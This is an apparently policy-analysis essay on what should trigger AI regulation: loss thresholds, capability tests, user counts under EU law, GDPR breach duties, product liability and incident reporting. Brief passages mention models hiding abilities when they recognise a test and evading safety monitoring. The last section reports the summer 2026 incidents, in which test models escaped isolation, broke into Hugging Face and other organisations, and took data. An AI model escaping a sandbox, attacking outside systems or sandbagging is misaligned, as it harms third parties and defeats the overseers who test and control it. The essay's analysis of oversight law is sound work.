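Perplexity is $e^L$, where $L$ is a model's loss, and a lower value is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He wants developers to compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. In Kaplan's summary of the proposal, each laboratory would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

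OpenAI published figures for its own models with the proposal. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the correct next token, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 47%. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68.

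Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate but takes less than five months at the new one, which would leave a legislature very little time to set a limit in that range. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, since OpenAI measured loss on a small set of text from its own codebase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that it is an artefact but considers it possible.

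Kaplan replied that loss is a useful research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit, the first being that it ignores reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures, which use Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table's last column adds the scores that Ho and colleagues had published a year earlier.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Ho and colleagues' scale |
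|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 | 1.77 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 | 2.28 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but very different capabilities. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140. The public scale puts the four OpenAI models in the same order as Anthropic's index, which helps support the index because it includes private tests and comes from a competitor of OpenAI.

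The second drawback Kaplan raises is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model, for instance by changing how it trains, and so avoid the limit with almost no downside. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply, adds that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments. The company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

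A common limit on loss would also need a common unit. Each company measures loss on its own data, and the result depends on how its software divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a company that uses them will have a higher loss per token even if its model is just as good. Regulators could require a standard test text and measure loss per character, but they would have to keep the text secret so that nobody trained on it.

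In Kaplan's view, loss usually sets "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", so a low loss is a good reason to cover a model, but a high loss is a poor reason to exempt one. For deciding which models to cover, loss has an advantage over training compute because better training methods lower the loss even if they use fewer operations. A regulator could therefore cover any model that falls below a loss threshold or exceeds a compute threshold.

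Kaplan would instead combine three measures: capability after all training, the ability to evade safety monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly argues that monitoring and AI's share of development work deserve at least as much attention as performance. These measures relate more directly to the danger that worries both companies, AI that improves itself without human oversight. They are also newer and harder to define than loss, and a company could dispute almost any figure for how much AI speeds up its research.

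### Why a test result is hard to use in law

For several years, a developer could show that its model was not dangerous by pointing to a hard benchmark that the model failed. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a LessWrong post, describes how this became difficult in early 2026 as models neared the top scores on the available tests, including METR's. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR was still struggling with the problem in November for capabilities that matter to AI research. A saturated benchmark can still show that a model has an ability, but it cannot rule out a greater one. A developer also cannot use such a benchmark to rebut the AI Act's presumption, because its model and the frontier models all get nearly full marks.

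Results also depend on how much computation the model may use during the test. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute raised the limit on tokens an agent could use per task. About 8% of its narrow cybersecurity tasks required a budget of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

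Suppose a law covers any model that succeeds four times out of five at cybersecurity tasks that take an expert eight hours. AISI estimates that the best current models reach about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million, so the law would cover them only if they were tested with the larger budget. A legal threshold therefore has to specify a token budget as well as a score, and regulators would have to raise the budget as tokens get cheaper, because criminals will be able to afford more of them.

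More computation does not always raise a model's score. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where a model can check its own work, as in programming. A regulator could therefore keep raising the budget until the score levels off, though for the hardest tasks this may be expensive.

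A model that recognises a test may also hide an ability or act more cautiously than it would for a real user. A low score would then be a poor measure of the danger. Testers can make their tests more realistic, but they cannot easily prove that a model has not recognised them. This is a bigger problem for a legal threshold than for ordinary research, because a single misleading result could exempt a model from further scrutiny.

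Finally, a developer knows its planned compute before training and the loss after pretraining, but it knows the model's full capability only once reinforcement learning is complete. By then, the developer may already be using the model internally. A capability trigger therefore cannot impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the model from theft. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that laboratories wait a set number of days after training before they use a model that advances the frontier for AI research. Regulators could use such a pause for testing.

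### Comparison with the GDPR's criteria

A capability test, like the GDPR's criteria for high risk, requires the regulated company to judge the danger of its own product. Both are also circular, since the company has to assess the danger to learn whether the law requires an assessment. A data controller can make a rough first assessment in an afternoon, but dangerous-capability tests can require specialists, volunteers and a great deal of computation. This is a strong reason to use compute or loss to decide which models developers must test.

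Overlapping criteria can distort both kinds of judgment. Patient records count twice under the Working Party's criteria, and an index with ten programming benchmarks similarly counts much the same skill ten times. The statistical method can estimate how difficult each benchmark is, but not how much weight programming should have in law.

Test results are easier to check than a controller's reasoning. A regulator with the model, the questions and the budget can repeat a test and compare the scores. If it doubts a controller's judgment that a group is not vulnerable, it can only disagree, as the French authority did when Discord decided it needed no impact assessment. Capability thresholds could therefore be more predictable than "high risk" if the law fixed the test conditions in advance. The thresholds in developers' own frameworks are closer to the GDPR's approach, since terms such as "basic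 technical backgrounds" leave as much room for interpretation as "large scale".

Unlike controllers, developers also have a commercial reason to report high scores. A company that advertises its model as the best in the world will struggle to persuade the Commission that the model is well behind the frontier. But this reason doesn't apply to capabilities that no company advertises, such as helping novices build weapons, or to models that a company only uses internally.

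## Number of users as the trigger

Training compute and test results describe the model, but the AI Act also makes a model's reach relevant, so a developer could face the duties for systemic risk partly because many people use its model. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), one of the Joint Research Centre's six studies, traces this idea to several provisions. Recital 110 says that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach. Recital 111 treats the two as alternatives, so that a model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a "significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". On that wording, a mediocre model could qualify if enough people used it.

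### What 10,000 business users decide

When the Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold, it must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. One is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The Commission must presume such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Another criterion is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

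The presumption establishes only one item on the list. A developer with 10,000 business users does not have to notify anyone, and its model stays outside the category until the Commission has considered the other criteria and designated it. The presumption at 10^25 operations has a much stronger effect, because it requires the developer to notify the Commission and to argue that its model should not be in the category. The Commission can also find that a model with fewer business users has a high impact, but it has to show this without the presumption.

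It is also doubtful whether reach alone could ever be enough. Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A developer of a popular but weak model could argue that this binding definition prevails over a non-binding recital. Röttger and colleagues consider it legally feasible to take reach into account, but propose it as one criterion among several. Reach would probably be most useful for a model whose capabilities are close to the frontier but hard to measure.

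A count of businesses is a rough guide to how many people use a model. A freelance designer counts as one business user, and so does a bank with 40,000 employees. Five hundred such banks would give 20 million people access to a model but reach only 5% of the threshold for the presumption. A freelancer who uses a personal account may not count at all. The count could also overstate use, because the annex refers to users to whom the model "has been made available". A cloud company that adds a model to its catalogue for 10,000 European customers might therefore meet the threshold before any of them has tried it.

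The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest online platforms, also uses a figure of 10,000 business users, and Meta has already won a case about it. The Commission had designated Facebook's Marketplace, where people advertise goods for sale, as a "gatekeeper" subject to the law's strictest rules. According to Agence Europe's *General Court annuls designation of Meta as gatekeeper only as regards Marketplace*, the Commission relied on data from the three years before the designation. But in July 2023 Meta had limited how many advertisements each user could publish, after which the criterion for identifying business users no longer worked. The court annulled the designation but did not decide that Marketplace was too small, and the Commission can try again if user numbers recover (Euronews, 2026). An AI developer would find it even harder to identify business users,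 since a business and a private person may type much the same questions into the same chatbot.

### How to count the users of a model

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model by giving it input and getting a response. This includes someone who asks a chatbot a question, but not someone who reads an article written by AI or whose email passes through an AI spam filter. The researchers leave out this indirect exposure because otherwise almost every internet user would be within reach of every major model. The drawback is that a model that 50 journalists use to write for 3 million readers has a reach of 50.

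They would count as a user anyone who sends more than $N$ requests to the model in a period $T$. They suggest a month for $T$, and a value of $N$ above 1 but low enough to include casual users. The choice of $N$ could change the count a great deal. Suppose that 5 million people try a model in one month, of whom 2 million send one or two requests, 2 million send between three and ten, and 1 million send more than ten. The model has 3 million users if $N$ is 2, but only 1 million if $N$ is 10.

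The count would come from hosts, meaning the companies that let people use the model. The host may be the developer, a cloud company that offers other developers' models, or a start-up with its own app. People can reach a model through a user interface, such as a website or an app, or through an API, a connection that lets other software send requests to the model. Every month, each host would report three numbers for each model, and the authority would add them up:

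$$R_m = \sum_h \left(U_{m,h} + I_{m,h} + A_{m,h}\right)$$

Here $R_m$ is the reach of model $m$. For each host $h$, $U$ is the number of registered users of its interface, $I$ is the number of IP addresses (which identify internet connections) from which unregistered people use the interface, and $A$ is the number of API customers. Each count includes only users, addresses or customers that make more than $N$ requests in the month.

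The authority needs reports on interfaces because one API customer can serve any number of people. Suppose a developer has 400,000 users of its own chat app and 3,000 API customers in the EU. One of those customers is a tutoring company whose app sends questions from 5 million pupils to the model.

| Who counts as a user | If only the developer reports | If the tutoring company also reports |
|---|---|---|
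| People on the developer's chat app | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| API customers | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Pupils on the tutoring app | 0 | 5,000,000 |
| Total reach | 403,000 | 5,403,000 |

A trigger of 3 million users would cover the model in the second case but not the first. The second total includes both the tutoring company, as an API customer, and its pupils, but one extra user doesn't change the result.

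Röttger and colleagues expect double counting to have a negligible effect. That's true in the example, where even 100,000 people using both apps would make the total only about 2% too high. Their expectation is less convincing for a model that many companies build into their products. If four apps have 1.5 million users each, mostly the same people, the reported total is 6 million, although fewer than 2 million people may use the model. The authority could correct this only by matching users across companies, which would create a privacy problem.

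The proposal has two thresholds. The first determines which hosts must report. The researchers expect it to be in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of hosts. The second determines when a model's reach becomes relevant to its systemic risk, and they suggest setting it in the millions of users. They do not choose exact figures because nobody outside the companies knows how many hosts there are or how many people use each model. They propose that hosts start reporting several months before the authority sets the thresholds.

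Easier sources of data would not work. Downloads, online mentions and search traffic measure popularity rather than use, and they cannot show when a model's use in the EU falls below a threshold. Surveys would fail because the AI Act regulates models rather than products, and few people know which version of a model they are using. If a developer moves 5 million users to a new model overnight, that model can exceed the trigger in its first month, while the old one may have no users by the time the authority finishes assessing it.

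Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows anyone to demand these reports. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall mainly on the companies that develop them and put them on the market, and the tutoring company in the example only uses someone else's model. Without its report, the authority would have only the count of 403,000.

### Widespread but less severe harm

The risks Röttger and colleagues have in mind come mostly from bias. A chatbot may consistently favour one side of a political question, reinforce stereotypes in the stories it writes, assume that American customs apply everywhere or repeat a mistake about climate change. Each conversation has little effect, but the effects add up. If a biased chatbot changes the vote of one user in a thousand, it changes 20 votes with 20,000 users and 20,000 votes with 20 million. This can happen even if the model is not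 especially capable and nobody misuses it.

The researchers accept that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", so they expect these harms to be less severe than those from frontier capabilities. They also consider these harms much more certain, and write that they are "almost certainly materialising right now". They base this on how widely people already use these models, without measuring how users' beliefs have changed. It's reasonable to infer from wide use that some harm is occurring, but not to infer how much.

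A less severe kind of harm needs different duties. The researchers compared their proposal with the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which singled out four types of risk, all from frontier capabilities. Some of its duties, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, do nothing about biased answers. Most were general enough to be useful, since a developer's report on its model could include tests for bias as well as for dangerous capabilities.

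Röttger and colleagues warn that a criterion based on reach alone would extend the duties to more developers and could dilute the Act's focus on the risks some people see as most critical. The regulator would also need experts on both kinds of risk, and rules about bias are more politically contentious than rules about weapons. The researchers do not weigh these drawbacks against the benefits.

The cost to companies would probably be modest if the trigger were in the millions, because few models have that many users and most of those come from developers that the Act already covers. A reach criterion could still cover more of these developers' models. A company may serve people who don't pay with a small, cheap model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, so the category may include its expensive model but not the one most people use. The regulator's limited time is likely to be a more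 serious problem. Unless it gets more staff, working on bias in popular chatbots will leave it less time for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

### The Digital Services Act's 45 million users

The EU has more experience with user numbers under the DSA. Garot's *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)* counted 26 designations in force (24 platforms and two search engines) before the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026. Several companies have challenged their designations in court, so judges have had to consider how to count users and whether user numbers are a fair basis for imposing duties.

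A platform's "active recipients" include anyone who sees the information it hosts, even if, as Garot explains, they do not click on anything, register or buy. The platform should avoid counting the same person twice, should leave out bots where it can, and may ignore accidental visits. The minimum length of a visit can be from 3 to 45 seconds, depending on the service. If most visitors stay for about 20 seconds, the choice of minimum could decide whether a service has tens of millions of users or hardly any. The Commission can lay down a binding method, but Garot found that it had issued only guidelines, in January 2023.

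This broad definition decided the case of Zalando, an online fashion shop that sells both its own stock and other sellers' goods. Only the part with other sellers is a platform under the DSA. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-348/23* (2025), a press release, more than 83 million people a month used the site. Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, based on other sellers' share of sales. It could not tell which visitors had seen those sellers' offers, partly because its product pages looked the same whoever was selling. The General Court, the EU's lower court, therefore allowed the Commission to count all 83 million.

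Neither figure is a good estimate. A share of sales is likely to be too low, because many people look at a product without buying it, and the full visitor count is too high, because some visitors must have seen only Zalando's own goods. Garot reports that the court saw no problem in overestimates, because designation depends on passing a threshold rather than on the exact number, whereas an underestimate would undermine the law's aims. But an overestimate matters if the true number is below 45 million, which is possible in Zalando's case. In effect, a company that cannot tell which users saw only its own goods has to accept the higher count. This gives companies a reason to keep better records, but the court has also accepted some over-inclusion in exchange for a simple test.

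The same court was stricter about how users are counted when the count determined a fee. Designated companies pay the Commission a supervisory fee that rises with their number of users. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, which the Commission had calculated from other companies' estimates of their user numbers. The court accepted the use of estimates but annulled the fee decisions because the Commission should first have set out its method in a separate legal act. The Commission has appealed. Garot argues that the rulings in effect oblige the Commission to adopt one method for every purpose, including designation.

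### Whether size alone can justify duties

In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), Amazon did not dispute that its shop had more than 45 million users in the EU, but argued that the threshold itself was unlawful. The EU General Court rejected all of its arguments, which an AI developer might also use.

One argument was that large marketplaces are safer than small ones because they care more about their reputations and check their sellers more carefully. The court answered that even if Amazon's checks had worked so far, its marketplace could still expose a large number of people to illegal content in future. Simple arithmetic partly supports the court. If 2% of visitors to a marketplace with 1 million users see an illegal product, that is 20,000 people. A marketplace with 50 million users would expose 100,000 people even at a rate of 0.2%.

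Amazon also argued that the law should have used qualitative criteria to judge each platform's actual effect on society. The Commission had considered this when drafting the law, but expected a case-by-case approach to be slower, more expensive and less certain. Amazon replied that the extra work would be manageable because there were so few very large platforms. The court was not persuaded, since a longer process would delay the duties and use up resources the Commission needed for supervision. Amazon's reply would be stronger for frontier AI, where a regulator has only a handful of developers to assess.

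Amazon's last objection concerned services dominant in a single country. A platform that everyone in Austria used would have about 9 million users, a fifth of the threshold, but could seriously damage an Austrian election. The court considered such a service less likely to cause risks at EU level. That is a fair reading of a law about EU-wide risks, but it may leave purely national dangers to national regulators, who cannot impose the strictest duties.

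Lawmakers have broad discretion in this field, so the court would have intervened only if their choice of a user threshold had been "manifestly inappropriate". It did not decide whether the number of users is a good measure of danger. It found that marketplaces could cause the harms that the law lists and that more users mean more people exposed. Size was therefore enough to bring Amazon under the duties without any finding about its own safety record, but only because size was plausibly linked to harm. That link would be weaker in a law about biological weapons, so the judgment offers less support for a user threshold there.

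The Court of Justice, the higher court, may still take a different view. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists appeals by Zalando and Amazon as pending in October 2026, along with a cross-appeal by the Commission in Amazon's case. It also reports that the General Court rejected a challenge by the pornography site Stripchat that month. The Commission had ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025, but the company argued that new data showed it should never have been designated (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). A Spanish notice of the judgment, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (InfoEUROPA, 2026), lists legal certainty, equal treatment and the right to be heard among the issues.

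### ChatGPT's status

The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. OpenAI's count of 159.1 million search users was far above the threshold, so the counting disputes that mattered in Zalando's case did not arise. The difficult question was how to classify ChatGPT. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". Vermeulen and Lemoine report that both OpenAI and the Commission had applied the law's general rules for search engines to ChatGPT since 2024.

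It's less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the part that retrieves information but not the part that talks. Vermeulen and Lemoine find that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They contrast this with Snapchat's designation, which covered its social network but not its messaging service. They add that OpenAI must also assess risks from "related systems", which might include the chat function. The scope could matter a great deal for users' mental well-being, one of the risks the law lists, because someone who confides in ChatGPT about depression may never trigger a web search.

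The choice of category also affects who is liable. Platforms are generally not liable for illegal user content that they don't know about, and Stan argues that classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI this protection. That would have been odd, since OpenAI's own model generates ChatGPT's answers.

The designation had changed little in law by early December 2026, because the extra duties do not apply until January 2027. Peers's list of court challenges, updated on 18 October, does not include one by OpenAI. From January, OpenAI will have to publish a searchable collection of the advertisements it shows. It had begun to extend advertising across Europe shortly before the designation. Approved researchers will be able to request data, for example to study which news sites ChatGPT cites. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Vermeulen and Lemoine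 think the Commission could now plausibly designate ChatGPT as a gatekeeper under the DMA, if it meets that law's thresholds.

The designation does not determine any OpenAI model's status under the AI Act, because the 159.1 million people use a service that can run on several models, and each model can also serve people through other companies' products. Still, the DSA already requires OpenAI to assess some of the harms that Röttger and colleagues want a reach criterion to address, including effects on elections. This weakens the case for adding such a criterion to the AI Act, at least for chatbots that search the web. A companion chatbot with 60 million European users that neither searched the web nor hosted public content would probably be outside the DSA's tier.

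### What a count of users misses

User numbers are a good proxy for harms that each user suffers separately, because twice as many users then means roughly twice as much harm. Misuse works differently. If a share $q$ of users would try to cause a disaster with the model's help, the chance that at least one of $n$ users would do so is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If there is one such person in a million, the chance that a service has at least one among its users is about 1% with 10,000 users, 63% with 1 million and 95% with 3 million. Nearly all of the increase in risk therefore comes well before a service reaches 45 million users. The formula also assumes that a service's users are a random sample of the population. Dangerous users are likely to look for the model that helps them most, so even a specialised model with a few thousand users may attract one.

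A model that only its developer's employees use has almost no reach. Röttger and colleagues would count people who use a model on a company's private system, but even the largest developer does not have millions of staff. The number of users is also a poor measure of how much work the model does. A few hundred researchers could direct 100,000 copies of a model at once, and a mistake by those copies could do far more damage than a few hundred ordinary users could.

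Models that anyone can download cause a different problem, because nobody has a complete list of who runs them. Röttger and colleagues don't count people who run a model only for themselves, since they expect such use to add little to the total. Small hosts may matter more. Suppose hosts must report only if they have at least 5,000 users, and 1,000 companies each run the same downloaded model for 2,000 people. The model has 2 million users, but the authority receives no reports about it. A lower threshold would bring these users into the count, but 1,000 more companies would have to file paperwork every month.

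Finally, a user threshold takes effect only after wide release. Suppose a new service gains 15 million users a month. It reaches 45 million at the end of its third month, but the DSA uses a six-month average, which is 52.5 million at the end of the sixth. Even if the Commission designated the service that same day, the duties would begin four months later, when it would have 150 million users. The delay is longer for ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Its duties will begin more than four years after release, although for part of that time ChatGPT had no search feature and the DSA's strictest tier did not yet apply to any service.

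The delay does less harm where a company can still fix the problem, such as by retraining a chatbot that gives biased answers. It matters more for a downloadable model, which the developer cannot recall once millions of people have copies. The delay mainly affects newcomers, because a company already in the DSA's top tier must assess an important new function before launching it. From January 2027, for example, OpenAI will have to assess some changes to ChatGPT before releasing them in the EU.

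## Harm and incidents as the trigger

Training compute, capability and user numbers can bring a company under a law before anyone has been hurt. Other legal consequences follow only after something has gone wrong. A victim can be entitled to compensation for damage. A company can be required to report an incident to an authority, even if no victim complains. If one kind of product keeps causing harm, the authorities can extend the law to all products of that kind, including those of companies that have harmed nobody.

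An authority can act on an incident report, or consider whether to extend a law, with much less proof than a court needs to award compensation. The court needs proof that one company's conduct caused one person's damage.

### Breach notification under the GDPR

A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or lets someone see it without permission. A hacker who tries to break in and fails has not caused one. After a breach, the controller's duties depend on the risk to the people concerned:

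- It must keep an internal record of every breach.
- Under Article 33, it must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely.
- Under Article 34, it must also tell the people themselves if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, with some exceptions, such as for data that encryption makes unreadable.

Suppose a clinic loses a laptop with 5,000 patient records. If the laptop is securely encrypted and the clinic has a backup, an internal record is probably enough. If it isn't encrypted, the clinic must notify the authority and almost certainly the patients. In both cases, the clinic's duty depends on an event that has happened and a forecast of its consequences, whether or not any patient has suffered yet.

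The Digital Omnibus proposal would limit notification to high-risk breaches, so authorities would hear about roughly the same breaches as the people affected. They would receive far fewer trivial reports, but they would also miss small breaches that can reveal a pattern, such as a fault in software that hundreds of clinics use. Notification would also depend more on how controllers interpret "high risk". The package is still under negotiation, so the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold remain in force.

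### Compensation for data protection breaches

Article 82 of the GDPR gives a right to compensation to anyone who suffers material or non-material damage because of an infringement. The Court of Justice explained what counts as damage in Case C-300/21, decided in May 2023. Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to infer people's political leanings, and had linked one man to a party he disliked. It had not passed this on to anyone, but he felt offended and asked for €1,000. The court held that a claimant must prove damage and a causal link, not just an infringement, but that national courts cannot require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

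In December 2023, hackers' theft of data from Bulgaria's tax authority led to a ruling that went further, Case C-340/21. The hackers had published the data of more than six million people online, and one of those affected claimed compensation because she feared that someone would misuse hers. The court held that such fear can itself be damage, even if nobody has misused the data, provided that the national court finds the fear well founded. It also held that the authority had to prove its security was adequate, although the theft alone did not prove otherwise.

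Realised harm is therefore a less demanding condition in data protection than the term suggests, since a reasonable fear of future harm can satisfy it. Even small awards may add up to a large total. If 1% of six million people each won €100, the compensation would come to €6 million. These rulings may also discourage openness. People who are notified of a breach learn that they may have a claim, so a controller has a financial reason to decide that the risk is not high.

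### Product liability for software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for damage that defective products cause, whether or not they were careless. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The previous directive, from 1985, left unclear whether software counted.

The damage can be death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss of data. Only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes. If an AI agent deletes a customer's family photographs, she may have a claim against its maker, but a company whose accounts it deletes has to rely on its contract or on other national law. A biased answer or a breach of privacy is not enough without one of the listed kinds of damage.

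The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which could be very hard with an AI model. The directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only need to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

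The presumption about safety rules connects the two kinds of trigger, because a company that ignores a duty that applies before any harm occurs may later find it harder to defend itself against a claim. Authorities rarely notice a missing precaution, and the presumption partly addresses this problem because an injured customer has a reason to look for one.

### What counts as an AI incident

Lawmakers disagree about whether an AI incident requires harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that most official definitions require it, while some public databases also include near misses. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads "directly or indirectly" to one of four kinds of harm. SB 53 mostly requires harm too, and New York's RAISE Act has adopted SB 53's definition. An earlier version of the New York law tied incidents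 to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
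| SB 53 | Death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | The same as SB 53 | 72 hours |

Under the AI Act, the company must report as soon as it establishes that a link between its system and the harm is reasonably likely. The deadlines in the table are the latest dates allowed. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the company may send an incomplete report first. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. Evidence improves after an accident only if somebody preserves it, and this rule helps with that.

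These duties cover few systems so far, because the rules that classify most stand-alone AI systems as high-risk take effect only on 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must separately report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover this duty. The EU's code of practice partly fills the gap by setting deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

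SB 53's clause on deception is the main exception to the rule that triggers require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) identifies it as the only trigger in either law that works without confirmed harm, apart from a partial exception for fundamental rights in the AI Act. The clause does not apply to behaviour in a test designed to elicit it. Without this exclusion, a developer that tested its models thoroughly would have to report the deception its own tests elicited.

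Many countries do not require incident reporting. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contains 105 entries on incident reporting, 78 of which record the absence of a rule. Only two of the United Kingdom's 44 provisions on the governance of general-purpose AI were about reporting serious incidents.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models were supposed to work in isolated environments without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some of them got out, broke into the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data. They did so mainly to look for solutions to the test. No human had told them to attack anyone. Anthropic said that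 a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, after the agents had caused an outage, the company's security staff repaired the affected service without realising what the behaviour meant, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, the company linked it to the break-in the next day, and it disclosed its part on 21 July.

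| Legal consequence | Did the Hugging Face incident set it off? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report under SB 53 | No | It caused no known death or injury |
| Breach notification under the GDPR | Possibly, for Hugging Face | Only if the breach affected personal data that the GDPR covers |
| Incident report under the AI Act | Disputed | The models were in testing |
| Claim under the new Product Liability Directive | No | The victim was a company, and the directive did not yet apply |

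The GDPR puts the duty on whoever was responsible for the stolen data, so it would have fallen mainly on the victim of the attack, and the developer of the attacking models had no equivalent duty. SB 53's definition of an incident would probably have excluded the attack even if the models had been above the law's compute threshold, which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has blamed for leaving the attack outside the law. The deception clause might have applied, although OpenAI could have argued that the behaviour arose in a test of hacking skills. New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference, because its law defines an incident in the same way.

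California therefore learnt of the incident only because OpenAI chose to disclose it. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, which made silence riskier for OpenAI. If the agents had broken into a company that never noticed, disclosure would have depended much more on OpenAI's good will.

### The Commission's response and the exemption for research

On 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the incidents, the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Both companies gave it documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to The Next Web's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that its requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

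By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Citing Bloomberg, Stanciuc adds that investigations could begin in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales.

The incidents almost certainly involved the kinds of risk the AI Act is meant to address. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the systemic risks that developers must address. The dispute is about whether the Act applies to models in testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and separately exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research.

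The companies can point out that both incidents happened during tests. The model most involved in the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only. The law firm Weil advises in *Are you a GPAI model provider* that models used only internally are generally outside the Act, as long as they are not essential for providing a product or service and do not affect people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) starts from the same incident and argues that the Act may cover models that a company never releases. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) had already set out arguments on both sides.

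The Act's exclusion for testing does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape hardly fits that definition, so the fact that this one reached Hugging Face's servers is a weak argument for coverage.

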